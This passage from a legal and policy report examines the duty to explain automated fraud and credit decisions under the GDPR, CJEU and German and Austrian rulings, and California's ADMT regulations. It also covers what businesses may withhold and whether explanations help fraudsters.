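- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when an agency gives everyone aged 30 to 39 the same number of points.

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's score. She could then check whether the information was accurate. The Vienna court considered this essential, because a controller could give false explanations if nobody could check them. It asked the Court of Justice how much information Article 15(1)(h) requires.

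### What the Court of Justice decided

The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. The judges reasoned mainly from the article's purpose, which is to give people the information they need to express their point of view and contest the decision. People cannot do either properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision.

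The court's ruling settled the main dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. Wachter and colleagues were still right that a recital cannot create a right, and the court used recital 71 only to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

The court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot choose the least demanding translation.

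The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" were important for CK, because the profile behind the refusal may not have been the one she received. If so, Dun & Bradstreet has to give her access to the profile it produced for the phone operator and explain why the two results differed. Similarly, A's bank could not answer her request by describing its usual security checks if a graph model had caused the freeze.

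The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough for CK. The judges did not go through the other items on that list, but they repeated the authorities' guidance that a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

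At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used. According to the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the court, she must also be able to understand how the controller used them. The complexity of the process does not release the controller from its duty, so a bank cannot refuse to explain a freeze on the grounds that its graph neural network has too many weights for anyone to follow. Selbst and Powles similarly wrote in 2017 that firms cannot lawfully use a technology that is unable to provide what the law requires.

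The judges recognised a narrower right to check than the Vienna court wanted. They held that the right to verify one's personal data comes from the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the right to an explanation. A could therefore find out that the bank has recorded the wrong phone under her name, but she has no clear right to the material she would need to test whether the bank's explanation matches its model. The law requires a true explanation, but the recipient will often have to take it on trust. If a controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

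### Explaining what would have changed the result

The court suggested that a national court could find a profile sufficiently explained if the controller tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the decision.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), because opening up a complex model to the people it affects faces major legal and technical barriers. Under their proposal, a lender that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 could tell her that it would have granted the loan if she had earned £45,000. She learns why she was refused, what she might contest and what she would have to change next time, without the lender having to reveal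 its formula or her having to understand it.

Such a statement is easy to understand because it leaves a lot out. The same applicant might also have got the loan if she had owed less or had lived at her address for longer, and the lender chooses which change to mention. It could pick one she cannot make, or one that draws attention away from a factor it would rather not discuss. The court said only that a national court *could* accept this kind of information for profiling like CK's, so a controller that sends people one counterfactual and nothing else is taking a risk.

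No change to A's own activity would have prevented the freeze, but her device links are also data about her. If she had not shared a device with B, the average flag of her remaining neighbours would have been one third and her score 0.438, which is below the threshold. The bank could tell her that it would not have frozen her account if she had not shared a device with B. This explanation is short and accurate, and it gives her a specific claim to contest, but it also reveals that the bank suspects B.

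### Fines for poor explanations

German authorities punished poor explanations before the Court of Justice ruled. In Berlin, a man with a good credit rating and a high regular income applied for a credit card on a bank's website. The bank's algorithm combined his answers with data from outside sources and rejected him. He doubted the result and asked for an explanation, but the bank sent him only generic information about its scoring, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023).

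The Berlin authority (BlnBDI) fined the bank €300,000 in 2023, according to its *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). The authority did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies it in the entry *Deutsche Kreditbank*. NCPDP's *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority, explains the Berlin authority's reasoning that a bank must tell rejected applicants its main reasons, including the data and factors behind the decision and the criteria for refusal. In setting the amount, the Berlin authority considered the bank's high turnover and its deliberate choice to design the application process this way.

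Wachter and colleagues warned in 2017 that it would be highly controversial to fine controllers before the law clearly defined their duties. The Berlin authority fined a controller almost two years before the Court of Justice defined the duty to explain automated decisions. It relied on Article 15(1)(h), the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the GDPR's general principle of transparency.

The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had used algorithms to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit, and did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve its process, and the company accepted the penalty. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, said that a company that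 lets software make decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in terms they can understand.

### How detailed the explanation must be

In Austria, a man applied to an energy supplier through an agent in October 2023. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The rating came from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier said that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people check them all. Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the decision of the Austrian data protection authority on his complaint, orders KSV1870 to send him a full explanation within four weeks. It must cover:

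- the specific personal data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score;
- the importance of each piece of input data and how it influenced the result;
- the possible effects of the score on whether he can obtain, keep or lose a contract.

An average person must also be able to understand all of this. The first item is closer to the Vienna expert's list than anything the Court of Justice required, although a controller could describe its principles without disclosing a formula.

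The supplier received the same order. It had told the man that it rejected him because of the agency's score and referred him to the agency's information for the rest. The authority held that the supplier had not broken the prohibition in Article 22 but still owed him an explanation. On this approach, a customer of a bank that buys fraud scores from a vendor could demand an explanation from both, and the bank would need a contract that obliges the vendor to provide the details.

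The German case that led to the SCHUFA judgment ended similarly. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a woman known as OQ applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA must explain this particular score. It must identify the data it used, explain why they help predict repayment, rank them by influence and show how changes to them would have altered the score. Abstract or general information is not enough, according to a summary of the ruling by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce.

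SCHUFA may keep its formula and its statistical comparison groups secret, but the judges saw no good reason for it to withhold the rest, because it had already announced a new score that consumers can calculate for themselves. The new score uses 12 criteria with published points, while the old system drew on more than 250 possible factors. A firm can therefore make its decisions easier to explain by choosing a simpler model, but a fraud team that did this would also show fraudsters how to keep their scores low. SCHUFA can appeal against the ruling.

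Some people have also won compensation. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) held that a credit agency must explain which input data affected a score, how, and with what weight. It also held that a person can claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes. BvD-News (2025), the magazine of a German association of data protection officers, reports awards against SCHUFA of €3,000 in Bayreuth and €1,000 in Bamberg. These sums are small for a large firm, but the same failure may affect thousands of customers.

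### Where the duty stops

Other claimants have failed because they could not show that a solely automated decision had taken place. In *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025), the Munich regional court LG München II dismissed a claim about a score because it found no such decision, and it held that the claimant therefore could not demand the logic of the algorithm. It added that the controller could rely on its trade secrets.

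Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took an equally strict view of this condition in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a judgment of 11 June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain it. A lower court ruled in his favour because such companies could automatically refuse to let customers whose scores were too low pay by instalments or on account. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling because the lower court had established only that an automated decision was possible, not that anyone had taken a specific one about him or what effect it had.

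This condition is a particular obstacle in fraud cases because people often do not know that a decision has taken place. A shop may respond to a customer's score by simply no longer offering her the option to pay later. A vendor may also hold a high fraud score for A for years. On the Austrian view, until somebody acts on that score, she can ask for a copy of it, but the vendor does not owe her an explanation of the logic.

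The cases on the content of explanations all concern credit, except for the Amsterdam judgments on Uber and Ola. The wording of Article 15(1)(h) is the same for fraud, so the same standard should apply. But controllers that fight fraud have stronger arguments for withholding details.

### Six tests for an explanation

The text of the GDPR and the rulings on it yield six tests for an explanation of an automated fraud decision:

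1. It must be specific. The controller has to explain the decision about this person, and a general description of its system is not enough.
2. It must be true. The controller has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, including the effect of any score it bought.
3. It must cover the data and their influence. The person has to be able to tell which of her data the controller used. German and Austrian rulings also require the controller to explain how much each factor mattered.
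4. It must be intelligible. An average person has to be able to understand it, so a formula or a list of every step will not do, and the complexity of the model is no excuse.
5. It must be usable. The person needs enough information to give her side of the story and contest the decision. A statement of what would have changed the result can help with this.
6. It must state the consequences. The controller has to tell the person what the score can lead to, such as a frozen account.

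## What California's privacy rules require

Like the GDPR, the CCPA calls for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. It leaves the details to the California Privacy Protection Agency, whose rules are more specific than the GDPR about what a business must tell people. But the rules cover fewer fraud decisions than the GDPR does and exclude most of those that banks make about personal customers.

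The current text of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) start on 1 January 2027. Consumers cannot yet exercise the corresponding rights, so no court has interpreted them.

### When a human is involved

In the regulations, ADMT means technology that makes decisions from personal information in place of a human, either wholly or substantially. It substantially replaces a human when a business bases a decision on its output without human involvement. Under section 7001(e), human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

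1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of these conditions, the technology is still ADMT. An investigator at the fictional customer A's bank would fail the second condition if she looked only at the score. She would probably fail the first too, because she could hardly interpret the score without seeing the linked accounts.

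Fixed rules can count as ADMT too. The regulations exclude ordinary tools such as firewalls, databases and spreadsheets, but only if they do not replace human decisionmaking. A spreadsheet of banned users counts as ADMT if the system automatically blocks everyone on it.

The California test does not require anyone to contact the person affected. The Uber drivers' case in Amsterdam could have ended differently under this test, because the court there gave weight to the lack of evidence that anyone had spoken to three of them. A Californian platform could meet all three conditions with a reviewer who understands the score, studies the file and is free to overrule the software, even if she never talks to the driver.

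The first condition also gives firms a reason to explain their models to their own staff. An investigator with a reliable account of why the model flagged someone can carry out a real review, which takes the decision outside the ADMT rules and removes the consumer's right to an explanation.

### Which decisions are significant

The duties apply only when a business uses ADMT to make a significant decision, which section 7001(ddd) defines as one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Unlike the GDPR's test, which depends on how seriously a decision affects the person, California's depends on whether the decision is on this list.

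Financial services include transmitting or exchanging funds, providing deposit or checking accounts, extending credit and offering instalment plans. The definition therefore covers a blocked transfer of any amount and a closed account. It probably covers a freeze too, because the bank refuses to transmit the customer's money while the freeze lasts. The regulations mention suspension for workers and students but not temporary measures in finance.

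An ordinary purchase is not on the list of significant decisions, so a shop whose fraud model cancels an order for a laptop owes the customer no explanation under these rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's November 2024 draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), included essential goods and services such as groceries, medicine and fuel. The agency later removed that category, along with insurance and criminal justice, to make the rules simpler to implement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. A refusal to let the customer pay in instalments would still be a significant decision.

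Removing a driver is the clearest case of a significant decision, because the list includes suspending and terminating independent contractors. The list covers assigning work only for employees, so a platform that offers fewer trips to self-employed drivers with high fraud scores is not making a significant decision on that ground. Marketplace sellers are harder to classify. They are not obviously contractors of the marketplace, but a marketplace that withholds their sales proceeds may be refusing to transmit funds.

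### Why most bank customers get nothing

The CCPA exempts personal information that businesses collect, process, sell or disclose subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law on how financial institutions handle customers' information (California Civil Code, section 1798.145(e)). The federal act protects information that a financial institution obtains in connection with a product for personal, family or household use, even if it comes from someone other than the customer. Financial institutions under the act include lenders and money transmitters as well as banks.

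This removes nearly every fraud decision about a personal account from the CCPA's scope. If A lived in California, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act would cover her bank's data on her payments, her devices and the results of its fraud investigations, so the CCPA would not entitle her to a notice, an appeal or an explanation of the model. The federal act would entitle her to a privacy notice and let her object to some sharing of her data, but it would not entitle her to the reasons for a freeze.

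The exemption depends on the data rather than on the type of firm, so banks still have some duties. The federal act does not protect information about accounts that people hold for business purposes. The CCPA can therefore cover a sole trader's business account, whose data are still about an identifiable person. It usually would not cover a large company's account, since only people who live in California count as consumers. A bank must also follow the ADMT rules when it uses software to reject job applicants or dismiss staff.

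The 2024 draft of the rules limited the term "significant decision" to decisions that use information outside the CCPA's exceptions for financial, credit and health data. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the reference to these exceptions from the final definition as unnecessary, because it considered the statute reasonably clear about which data it covers. The final list of significant decisions therefore includes transfers and deposit accounts, with no note that most decisions about them are exempt. The rules also do not explain how they apply to a model that mixes exempt data with other data, such as a graph model with some edges from a bank's records and others from an online shop's.

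Insurance customers face a similar gap. In an example from the regulations, Sloane submits personal information with a claim after a fire at her home. That information falls under California's Insurance Code, not the CCPA. If the insurer's software flags her claim as suspicious, the insurer owes her no explanation under the ADMT rules, even if nobody reviews the claim.

This leaves drivers and other platform workers, along with some sole traders, as the main people who can use the ADMT rules against a fraud decision.

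### The notice before use

Section 7220 requires a business to give people a "Pre-use Notice" at or before the point when it collects data it plans to process with automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). If it already holds the data for a different purpose, it must give the notice before it starts that processing. The notice must state the specific purpose of the processing, and a phrase such as "to make a significant decision" is too generic. It must also tell people how to opt out or appeal, how to request access, and that the business may not retaliate against them for using these rights.

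The notice must also explain in plain language how the technology works. This includes the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, and how the business uses it. The business may put this part behind a link, and it may leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against fraud. A delivery platform with a model like the one at A's bank might write:

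> We use software to decide whether to suspend couriers for suspected fraud. It gives each courier a score based on their own activity and on whether we have found fraud on accounts that share a device with theirs. We suspend couriers who score above 0.5, and no employee checks the score first. You can appeal to a person who can reverse the suspension.

A courier would see this notice when she signs up, perhaps years before a suspension. The 2024 draft also required a business to write to people within 15 business days of an adverse decision, telling them that it had used ADMT and that they could ask for access. The agency dropped this duty to reduce the number of notices businesses must send, and argued that the Pre-use Notice would still inform people. That argument is weak for fraud, because a message about a "security check" does not tell the recipient that a model made the decision,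 and she may not remember the earlier notice.

### Opting out or appealing

Section 7221 of the CCPA regulations lets consumers opt out of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for significant decisions. If a consumer opts out after the processing has begun, the business must stop using the technology on her within 15 business days of her request and tell its service providers to do the same. An unrestricted opt-out would undermine fraud prevention, because a thief could opt out before stealing anything.

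A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer. The appeal must be easy to use, and the reviewer must meet much the same conditions as the reviewer in the definition of ADMT and also consider the information the consumer submits. Two other exceptions cover hiring and admissions, and the allocation of work and pay, so they do not help a platform that suspends someone for fraud. Most fraud teams will probably choose the appeal, since people then need to review only contested decisions.

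The business must confirm receipt of an appeal within 10 business days and answer it within 45 calendar days. If it notifies the consumer and explains the delay, it can take up to 90 days in total. The regulations do not require the business to lift a suspension in the meantime, so a courier could lose three months of income before a person looks at her case.

She may also have to appeal without knowing the reasons. A request for access to the logic is a separate procedure with the same deadlines, and the business does not have to answer it first. She would do better to request access immediately and add to her appeal when the answer arrives, although the business may have decided the appeal by then.

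### The fraud exemption that the agency deleted

The 2024 draft would have let businesses refuse the opt-out without offering an appeal if the technology was necessary for security, fraud prevention or physical safety and they used it solely for that purpose. The agency removed this exemption from the final rules, so summaries based on the draft are out of date on this point.

The draft's wording applied the exemption to significant decisions as well as to some kinds of profiling, but the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) wrote in the accompanying statement of reasons that the exemption applied only to profiling at work, in education or in public places.

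The agency gave several reasons for the deletion in its final statement. It had meant the exemption only for certain kinds of profiling, which the final ADMT rules no longer cover as a separate category. It had also narrowed ADMT to decisions made without human involvement and had considered how likely businesses were to make significant decisions that way. It concluded that businesses could still protect themselves through the human appeal and their right to refuse opt-out requests they believe to be fraudulent.

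The first reason is sound if the agency has described its own intention correctly. The argument about likelihood is less convincing for fraud, where firms often block payments and accounts automatically because an employee would be too slow. The right to refuse fraudulent requests may also be narrow. A business needs a good-faith, reasonable and documented belief that the *request* is fraudulent, and must explain that belief to the person. A courier suspected of faking deliveries can still make a genuine request to opt out. In practice, the appeal is what protects fraud controls from the opt-out.

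Businesses can therefore keep using their fraud models after the deletion, but they must employ people who can overturn the results. Separate clauses still let them omit details from the notice and from their answers to access requests if disclosing those details would compromise their fraud prevention.

### What a business must explain on request

Section 7222 gives consumers the right to ask how a business used ADMT to make a significant decision about them. The business must verify who is asking and then explain the following in plain language:

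- the specific purpose for which it used the technology;
- the logic, in enough detail for the person to understand how the technology processed her information to generate an output about her;
- the outcome, and how the business used the output to reach it;
- her other rights under the CCPA, and the ban on retaliation.

The explanation of the logic has to concern the individual, so a general description of the system would not be enough. Under the regulations, the business "may" include the parameters that generated the output and the output itself. For account A, those would be the activity level, the average fraud flag of the neighbouring accounts, and the score of 0.679. Probably no one could understand the result without the neighbours' average fraud flag, but the business could argue that "may" makes including it optional.

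The draft rules were stricter, requiring the business to disclose the output, the key parameters and how they applied to the consumer, and to explain how the logic, "including its assumptions and limitations", was applied to her. The agency replaced this with what it calls a flexible, performance-based standard, which requires the answer to let the consumer understand the processing but does not prescribe what it must contain. The final rules still require the business to record the logic's assumptions and limitations, but in a risk assessment that the consumer cannot demand, although the agency and the attorney general can.

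A business that has used automated decision-making technology (ADMT) on someone more than four times in 12 months may explain the logic in aggregate. It can summarise the outputs over the year, name the parameters that affected them on average, and summarise how those parameters applied to that person. Fraud models often score people every day or with every payment. Decisions to allow a transaction count too, because a significant decision can provide a service as well as deny one. Many people will therefore pass the limit of four uses within a week.

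An average can hide the reason for a single decision. Suppose account A belongs to a sole trader in California and the bank scores it once a month. For 11 months none of the neighbouring accounts has a fraud flag, so the total before the sigmoid is −2.5 + 0.25 = −2.25 and the score is 0.095. In the twelfth month the bank confirms fraud on accounts B and C, the score rises to 0.679, and the bank freezes account A.

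| | Months 1 to 11 | Month 12 | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A's own activity | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contribution of the neighbours | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.095 | 0.679 | 0.144 |

On average, A's own activity and her neighbours mattered equally. In the month of the freeze, the neighbours contributed 12 times as much as her own activity. An aggregate explanation could therefore be accurate and still mislead her about why the bank froze her account. But the bank may aggregate only its explanation of the logic. It must still describe the outcome and how it used the output to reach that outcome, and she could argue that this requires it to discuss the score that triggered the freeze.

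The agency wants the explanation to help people decide whether to use their other rights, such as the right to correct inaccurate data. Under section 7023, a business can refuse a correction if it finds that the disputed data is more likely than not accurate. If the business did not collect the data and has no documents to support it, the consumer's own statement may be enough to show that the data is inaccurate. A courier who learns that the platform has linked her to somebody else's phone could use this right to have the link removed. She could not use it to dispute a fraud finding against the phone's owner, because that is information about him.

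When a vendor supplies the score, the business that made the decision must still explain it. A vendor that works as its service provider must help it respond, for example by handing over the consumer's data. The regulations do not require this help from an independent company that sells scores. In Europe, such a company could itself owe the person an explanation after the SCHUFA judgment.

### Objections from both sides

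The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued that the draft exceeded the California Privacy Protection Agency's powers, intruded on work by the legislature and the governor to regulate ADMT, and conflicted with existing statutory exemptions. Other commenters said the definitions had no meaningful connection to privacy. The agency replied in its *FSOR Appendix B* that the definitions were within its authority and served the purposes of the CCPA.

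The California Privacy Protection Agency nevertheless made large concessions. Its draft had also counted technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision as ADMT, so a score that an employee used as a key factor could trigger the rules. The agency limited the definition to decisions without human involvement after commenters asked it to follow other jurisdictions more closely. It also gave businesses until 2027 to comply and added protection for trade secrets. It now estimates that 10% of the businesses covered by its analysis, or 5,233 firms, will have to follow the ADMT rules, at a cost of about $448 million over ten years. The number of firms is a rough estimate based on the agency's own knowledge of how businesses use such technology.

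Consumer advocates had the opposite complaint, that a business could escape the narrower rules by adding an employee at the end of an automated process. The three conditions for human involvement partly address this objection, since an employee who only approves scores does not satisfy them. But a consumer cannot see whether the reviewer met those conditions and cannot sue to find out. She can send the agency a sworn complaint, and the agency must tell her in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why. The agency defended the narrower definition as a way to concentrate on the riskiest uses for now, and said it may revisit the definition later.

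Colorado's SB 26-189 sets a different threshold from California's. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, which could include decisions that an employee makes with the help of a score. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

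### How the duties compare with the GDPR's

| | GDPR | California's ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions on a fixed list, made without human involvement |
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed, with notice and an opt-out or appeal |
| Fraud decisions on personal bank accounts | Covered | Almost all exempt |
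| Explanation of the individual result | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | How the technology processed the person's data to produce the output; an aggregate answer is possible after more than four uses in a year |
| Normal time limit | One month | 45 days, or up to 90 with notice |
| Human review | Right to human intervention | Appeal to a human reviewer, unless the business offers an opt-out |
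| Enforcement | Data protection authorities and courts | The agency and the attorney general |

The agency described its final definition of a significant decision as consistent with the GDPR. The two laws overlap considerably for work and lending, but a European court can extend the GDPR to any decision with serious effects, whereas California's rules cover only the decisions on a list that the agency would have to expand. Where both laws apply, they require similar kinds of explanation, which must concern the individual and be in language she can understand.

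A platform that suspends couriers in Berlin and Los Angeles could use one form of explanation in both cities if it follows the stricter European rulings, which require it to state how much each factor mattered and to explain the particular decision. An explanation that meets only the Californian minimum, with yearly averages and no factor weights, would probably not meet the European requirements in Berlin.

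## What a business may withhold from the explanation

The bank that froze account A may have four reasons to withhold details: its formula may be a trade secret, the details may help fraudsters, the evidence concerns other customers, and the bank may have reported A for suspected money laundering. Both laws allow a business to withhold some information on each ground. Under the GDPR, a controller that claims secrecy may have to justify the claim to a data protection authority or a court, while in California the business mostly decides for itself what to withhold.

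### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret under EU law if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in the bank's model probably qualify, but the fact that the bank links accounts through shared devices probably doesn't, since Capital One's researchers and Curve have both published accounts of doing this.

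The GDPR deals with secrets in three places. Under Article 15(4), a person's right to a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Recital 63 extends this to the right of access in general and mentions trade secrets, but adds that the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information". Article 23 lets EU and national legislators restrict the right of access by law, provided the law respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate to a listed aim, such as protecting the rights of others.

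Austria's data protection act generally denied people access to information when giving it would compromise a business or trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy when it refused to tell CK more about her credit assessment. In its 2025 judgment, the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a provision like Austria's, because a member state cannot decide in advance how the interests balance in each case. The controller must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

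The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave, which reduces the controller's risk in disclosing this information to them. Disclosure may also help people who doubt the explanation they received, because an authority that holds the formula and the data could recalculate A's score, which A cannot do herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court could check the accuracy of an explanation as well as the claim of secrecy, but the CJEU mentioned only the weighing of interests in its answer.

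The judgment applies beyond trade secrets. *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, a commentary by the law firm Stibbe, reads it as covering every case in which an explanation would probably infringe other people's rights. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects further questions about when and how controllers should consult the authority, and a heavier workload for authorities. Read literally, the judgment requires a bank to send the authority the material every time it withholds something. It would be more practical for the bank to explain what it can, tell the customer that it has left something out, and give the authority the rest if she complains. The CJEU did not say whether that is enough.

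Under sections 7220(d) and 7222(c) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a business does not have to include trade secrets in its Pre-use Notice or in its answer to an access request. The business itself decides what meets the state's definition of a trade secret, and nobody reviews that decision unless the agency or the attorney general investigates.

In the notice, the two clauses apply only to the description of how the technology works. In an answer to an access request, they apply only to the logic and the outcome. A delivery platform must therefore tell a suspended courier the specific purpose for which it used ADMT, even if it regards everything else as secret.

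Under section 7222(f), a business that denies all or part of a verified request because of another law or an exception to the CCPA must also tell the consumer why, unless the law forbids it to. If it refuses only part of the request, it must answer the rest. It is uncertain whether the duty to give reasons covers trade secrets. Under section 7222(c), an answer "is not required to include" them, so a business could argue that leaving them out is not a denial. The courier would then receive a limited explanation without being told that anything had been left out.

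In its statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency justified both clauses as protection against public disclosure. That justification fits the notice better than the response to an access request, because every new courier sees the notice, while the business sends the response privately after verifying the requester's identity.

### Fraud detection methods

In California, the same two clauses expressly let a business omit information that would compromise its ability to resist fraudulent or illegal actions against itself or consumers, or to prosecute the people responsible. They set no minimum that it must still disclose. The word "would" requires more than a remote possibility of harm, but the business again makes that judgment. The agency's deletion of the opt-out exemption did not affect this rule.

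Article 15 of the GDPR has no such rule, so a controller has to find another basis. It can argue that its detection method is a trade secret, or that disclosure would harm the customers the method protects. The authority or court decides whether either argument holds. The controller can also rely on a national law made under Article 23, which allows restrictions for aims that include preventing and detecting crime. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 has a similar exemption, which suspends the right of access to the extent that an answer would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The firm first decides whether the exemption applies, and the regulator or a court can overrule the firm.

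The words "to the extent" require a reason for each item the firm withholds. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it refused completely on the basis of a general concern about its anti-fraud processes. A national law that exempted all fraud models from Article 15 would probably fail for the same reason as Austria's rule on trade secrets.

### Other people's personal data

A needs to know that the bank found fraud on accounts B and C, but those findings are also personal data about the holders of B and C. Under the GDPR, the procedure for deciding what to disclose is the same as for trade secrets. The CJEU took this procedure from an earlier ruling on evidence in civil cases, which allows a court to see other people's data so that it can decide how much of it a party may see.

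The CJEU also held that controllers should, wherever possible, answer in a way that does not infringe other people's rights. A's bank could tell her, without naming anyone, that it found fraud on two of the four accounts that share a device with hers. A may still identify B if she remembers who has used her phone.

Disclosure spreads a false accusation if the finding against B is wrong, but if the bank says nothing, A cannot challenge a mistake that froze her own account. The Vienna court asked whether a controller must disclose other people's data in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The CJEU gave no general answer and said the interests must be weighed case by case.

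Section 1798.145(k) of the CCPA provides that consumers' rights must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of other people. A business may withhold other people's data on that basis, although the California regulations do not list such data among the things it may omit. The business decides how to apply this limit too. But because the limit is in the CCPA itself, a business that relies on it to refuse part of a request must explain the refusal under section 7222(f) and disclose the rest.

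### Suspected money laundering

Banks must report customers they suspect of money laundering. Telling the customer, known as tipping off, is illegal. In the EU, the ban is currently in national laws based on a 2015 directive. From 10 July 2027 it will be in the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which will apply directly in every member state.

Fraud cases often lead to such reports because Article 69 requires a bank to report to the national financial intelligence unit when it suspects that money, whatever the amount, comes from crime, including fraud. The suspicion may rest on the people the customer deals with and on links between transactions, which is the kind of evidence a graph model uses.

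Article 73 forbids the bank from telling the customer that it has assessed her transactions for a report, that it has sent or will send information, or that an analysis of possible money laundering is under way or may follow. The ban has no end date. According to the regulation's preamble, it exists because disclosure could damage the reputation of people who may have done nothing wrong and could jeopardise the investigation.

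Article 76(5) of the same regulation gives customers a right to an explanation of decisions that result from automated processes. Because a person must review any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, this right covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR would not.

The rule limits these systems to data that the bank obtained through its anti-money-laundering checks on customers, and it is unclear whether a log of shared devices counts. The right to an explanation also does not apply "in relation to a report" under Article 69. On a narrow reading of this exception, the bank must still explain why it closed the account and may leave out only the report. On a broad reading, it may refuse to explain any decision connected with a report.

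The broad reading is flawed in practice because a bank that explained every closure except those that followed a report would tip off the customer by staying silent. The bank would have to give the same kind of answer whether or not there was a report, for example that it closed the account because of payments from accounts on which it had found fraud. Even this answer could be risky if the customer can infer from it that a money laundering analysis may follow.

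A customer who gets no explanation can still ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank handled her data lawfully, or go to court. The authority may tell her that it has made its checks and whether the processing was lawful, but she would not learn the reasons.

US law similarly bans the disclosure of suspicious activity reports. Under section 7222(f) of the California regulations, a business that is barred from revealing a report does not have to explain its refusal.

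### Does an explanation help fraudsters?

The argument for keeping fraud models secret depends on four premises:

1. Fraudsters do not already know what the model looks for.
2. An explanation would tell them.
3. They could then cheaply change what the model sees.
4. The firm would make fewer mistakes if it kept the model secret than if it disclosed the model and prepared for people to react.

Research on strategic classification tests these premises. It studies people who change their data to get a better result from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into groups such as "approve" and "refuse".

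Fraudsters often already know a good deal about how a secret classifier works. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which introduced the standard model, describes secrecy as "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the example of a German project that collected people's SCHUFA data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score. A fraud ring is better placed than a borrower to do this, because it can open 20 accounts, vary one thing at a time, and see which accounts the bank freezes.

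If three members of a fraud ring each received their exact score, activity level and average neighbour flag from the toy model, they could recover its formula by solving three equations, as long as their figures differed enough. Copying a real GNN would take far more explanations, but pooled explanations could also reveal parts of the graph. By contrast, telling A that her account shares devices with accounts used for fraud reveals one factor and no numbers.

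The cost of changing a signal matters just as much. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimated how costly it is for people to manipulate different behaviours and built those costs into the decision rule. In a large field experiment in Kenya, their rules outperformed rules from standard machine learning, and the method is designed to remain stable even when people know the rule in full. The experiment did not involve fraudsters, but the same reasoning applies to fraud signals:

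| Signal | What a fraudster must do to change it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment just above a fixed limit | Split the payment | Very low |
| Internet address | Use a service that hides it | Very low |
| Link through a device used in the past 120 days | Wait, or use another device | Low for one account, higher for hundreds |
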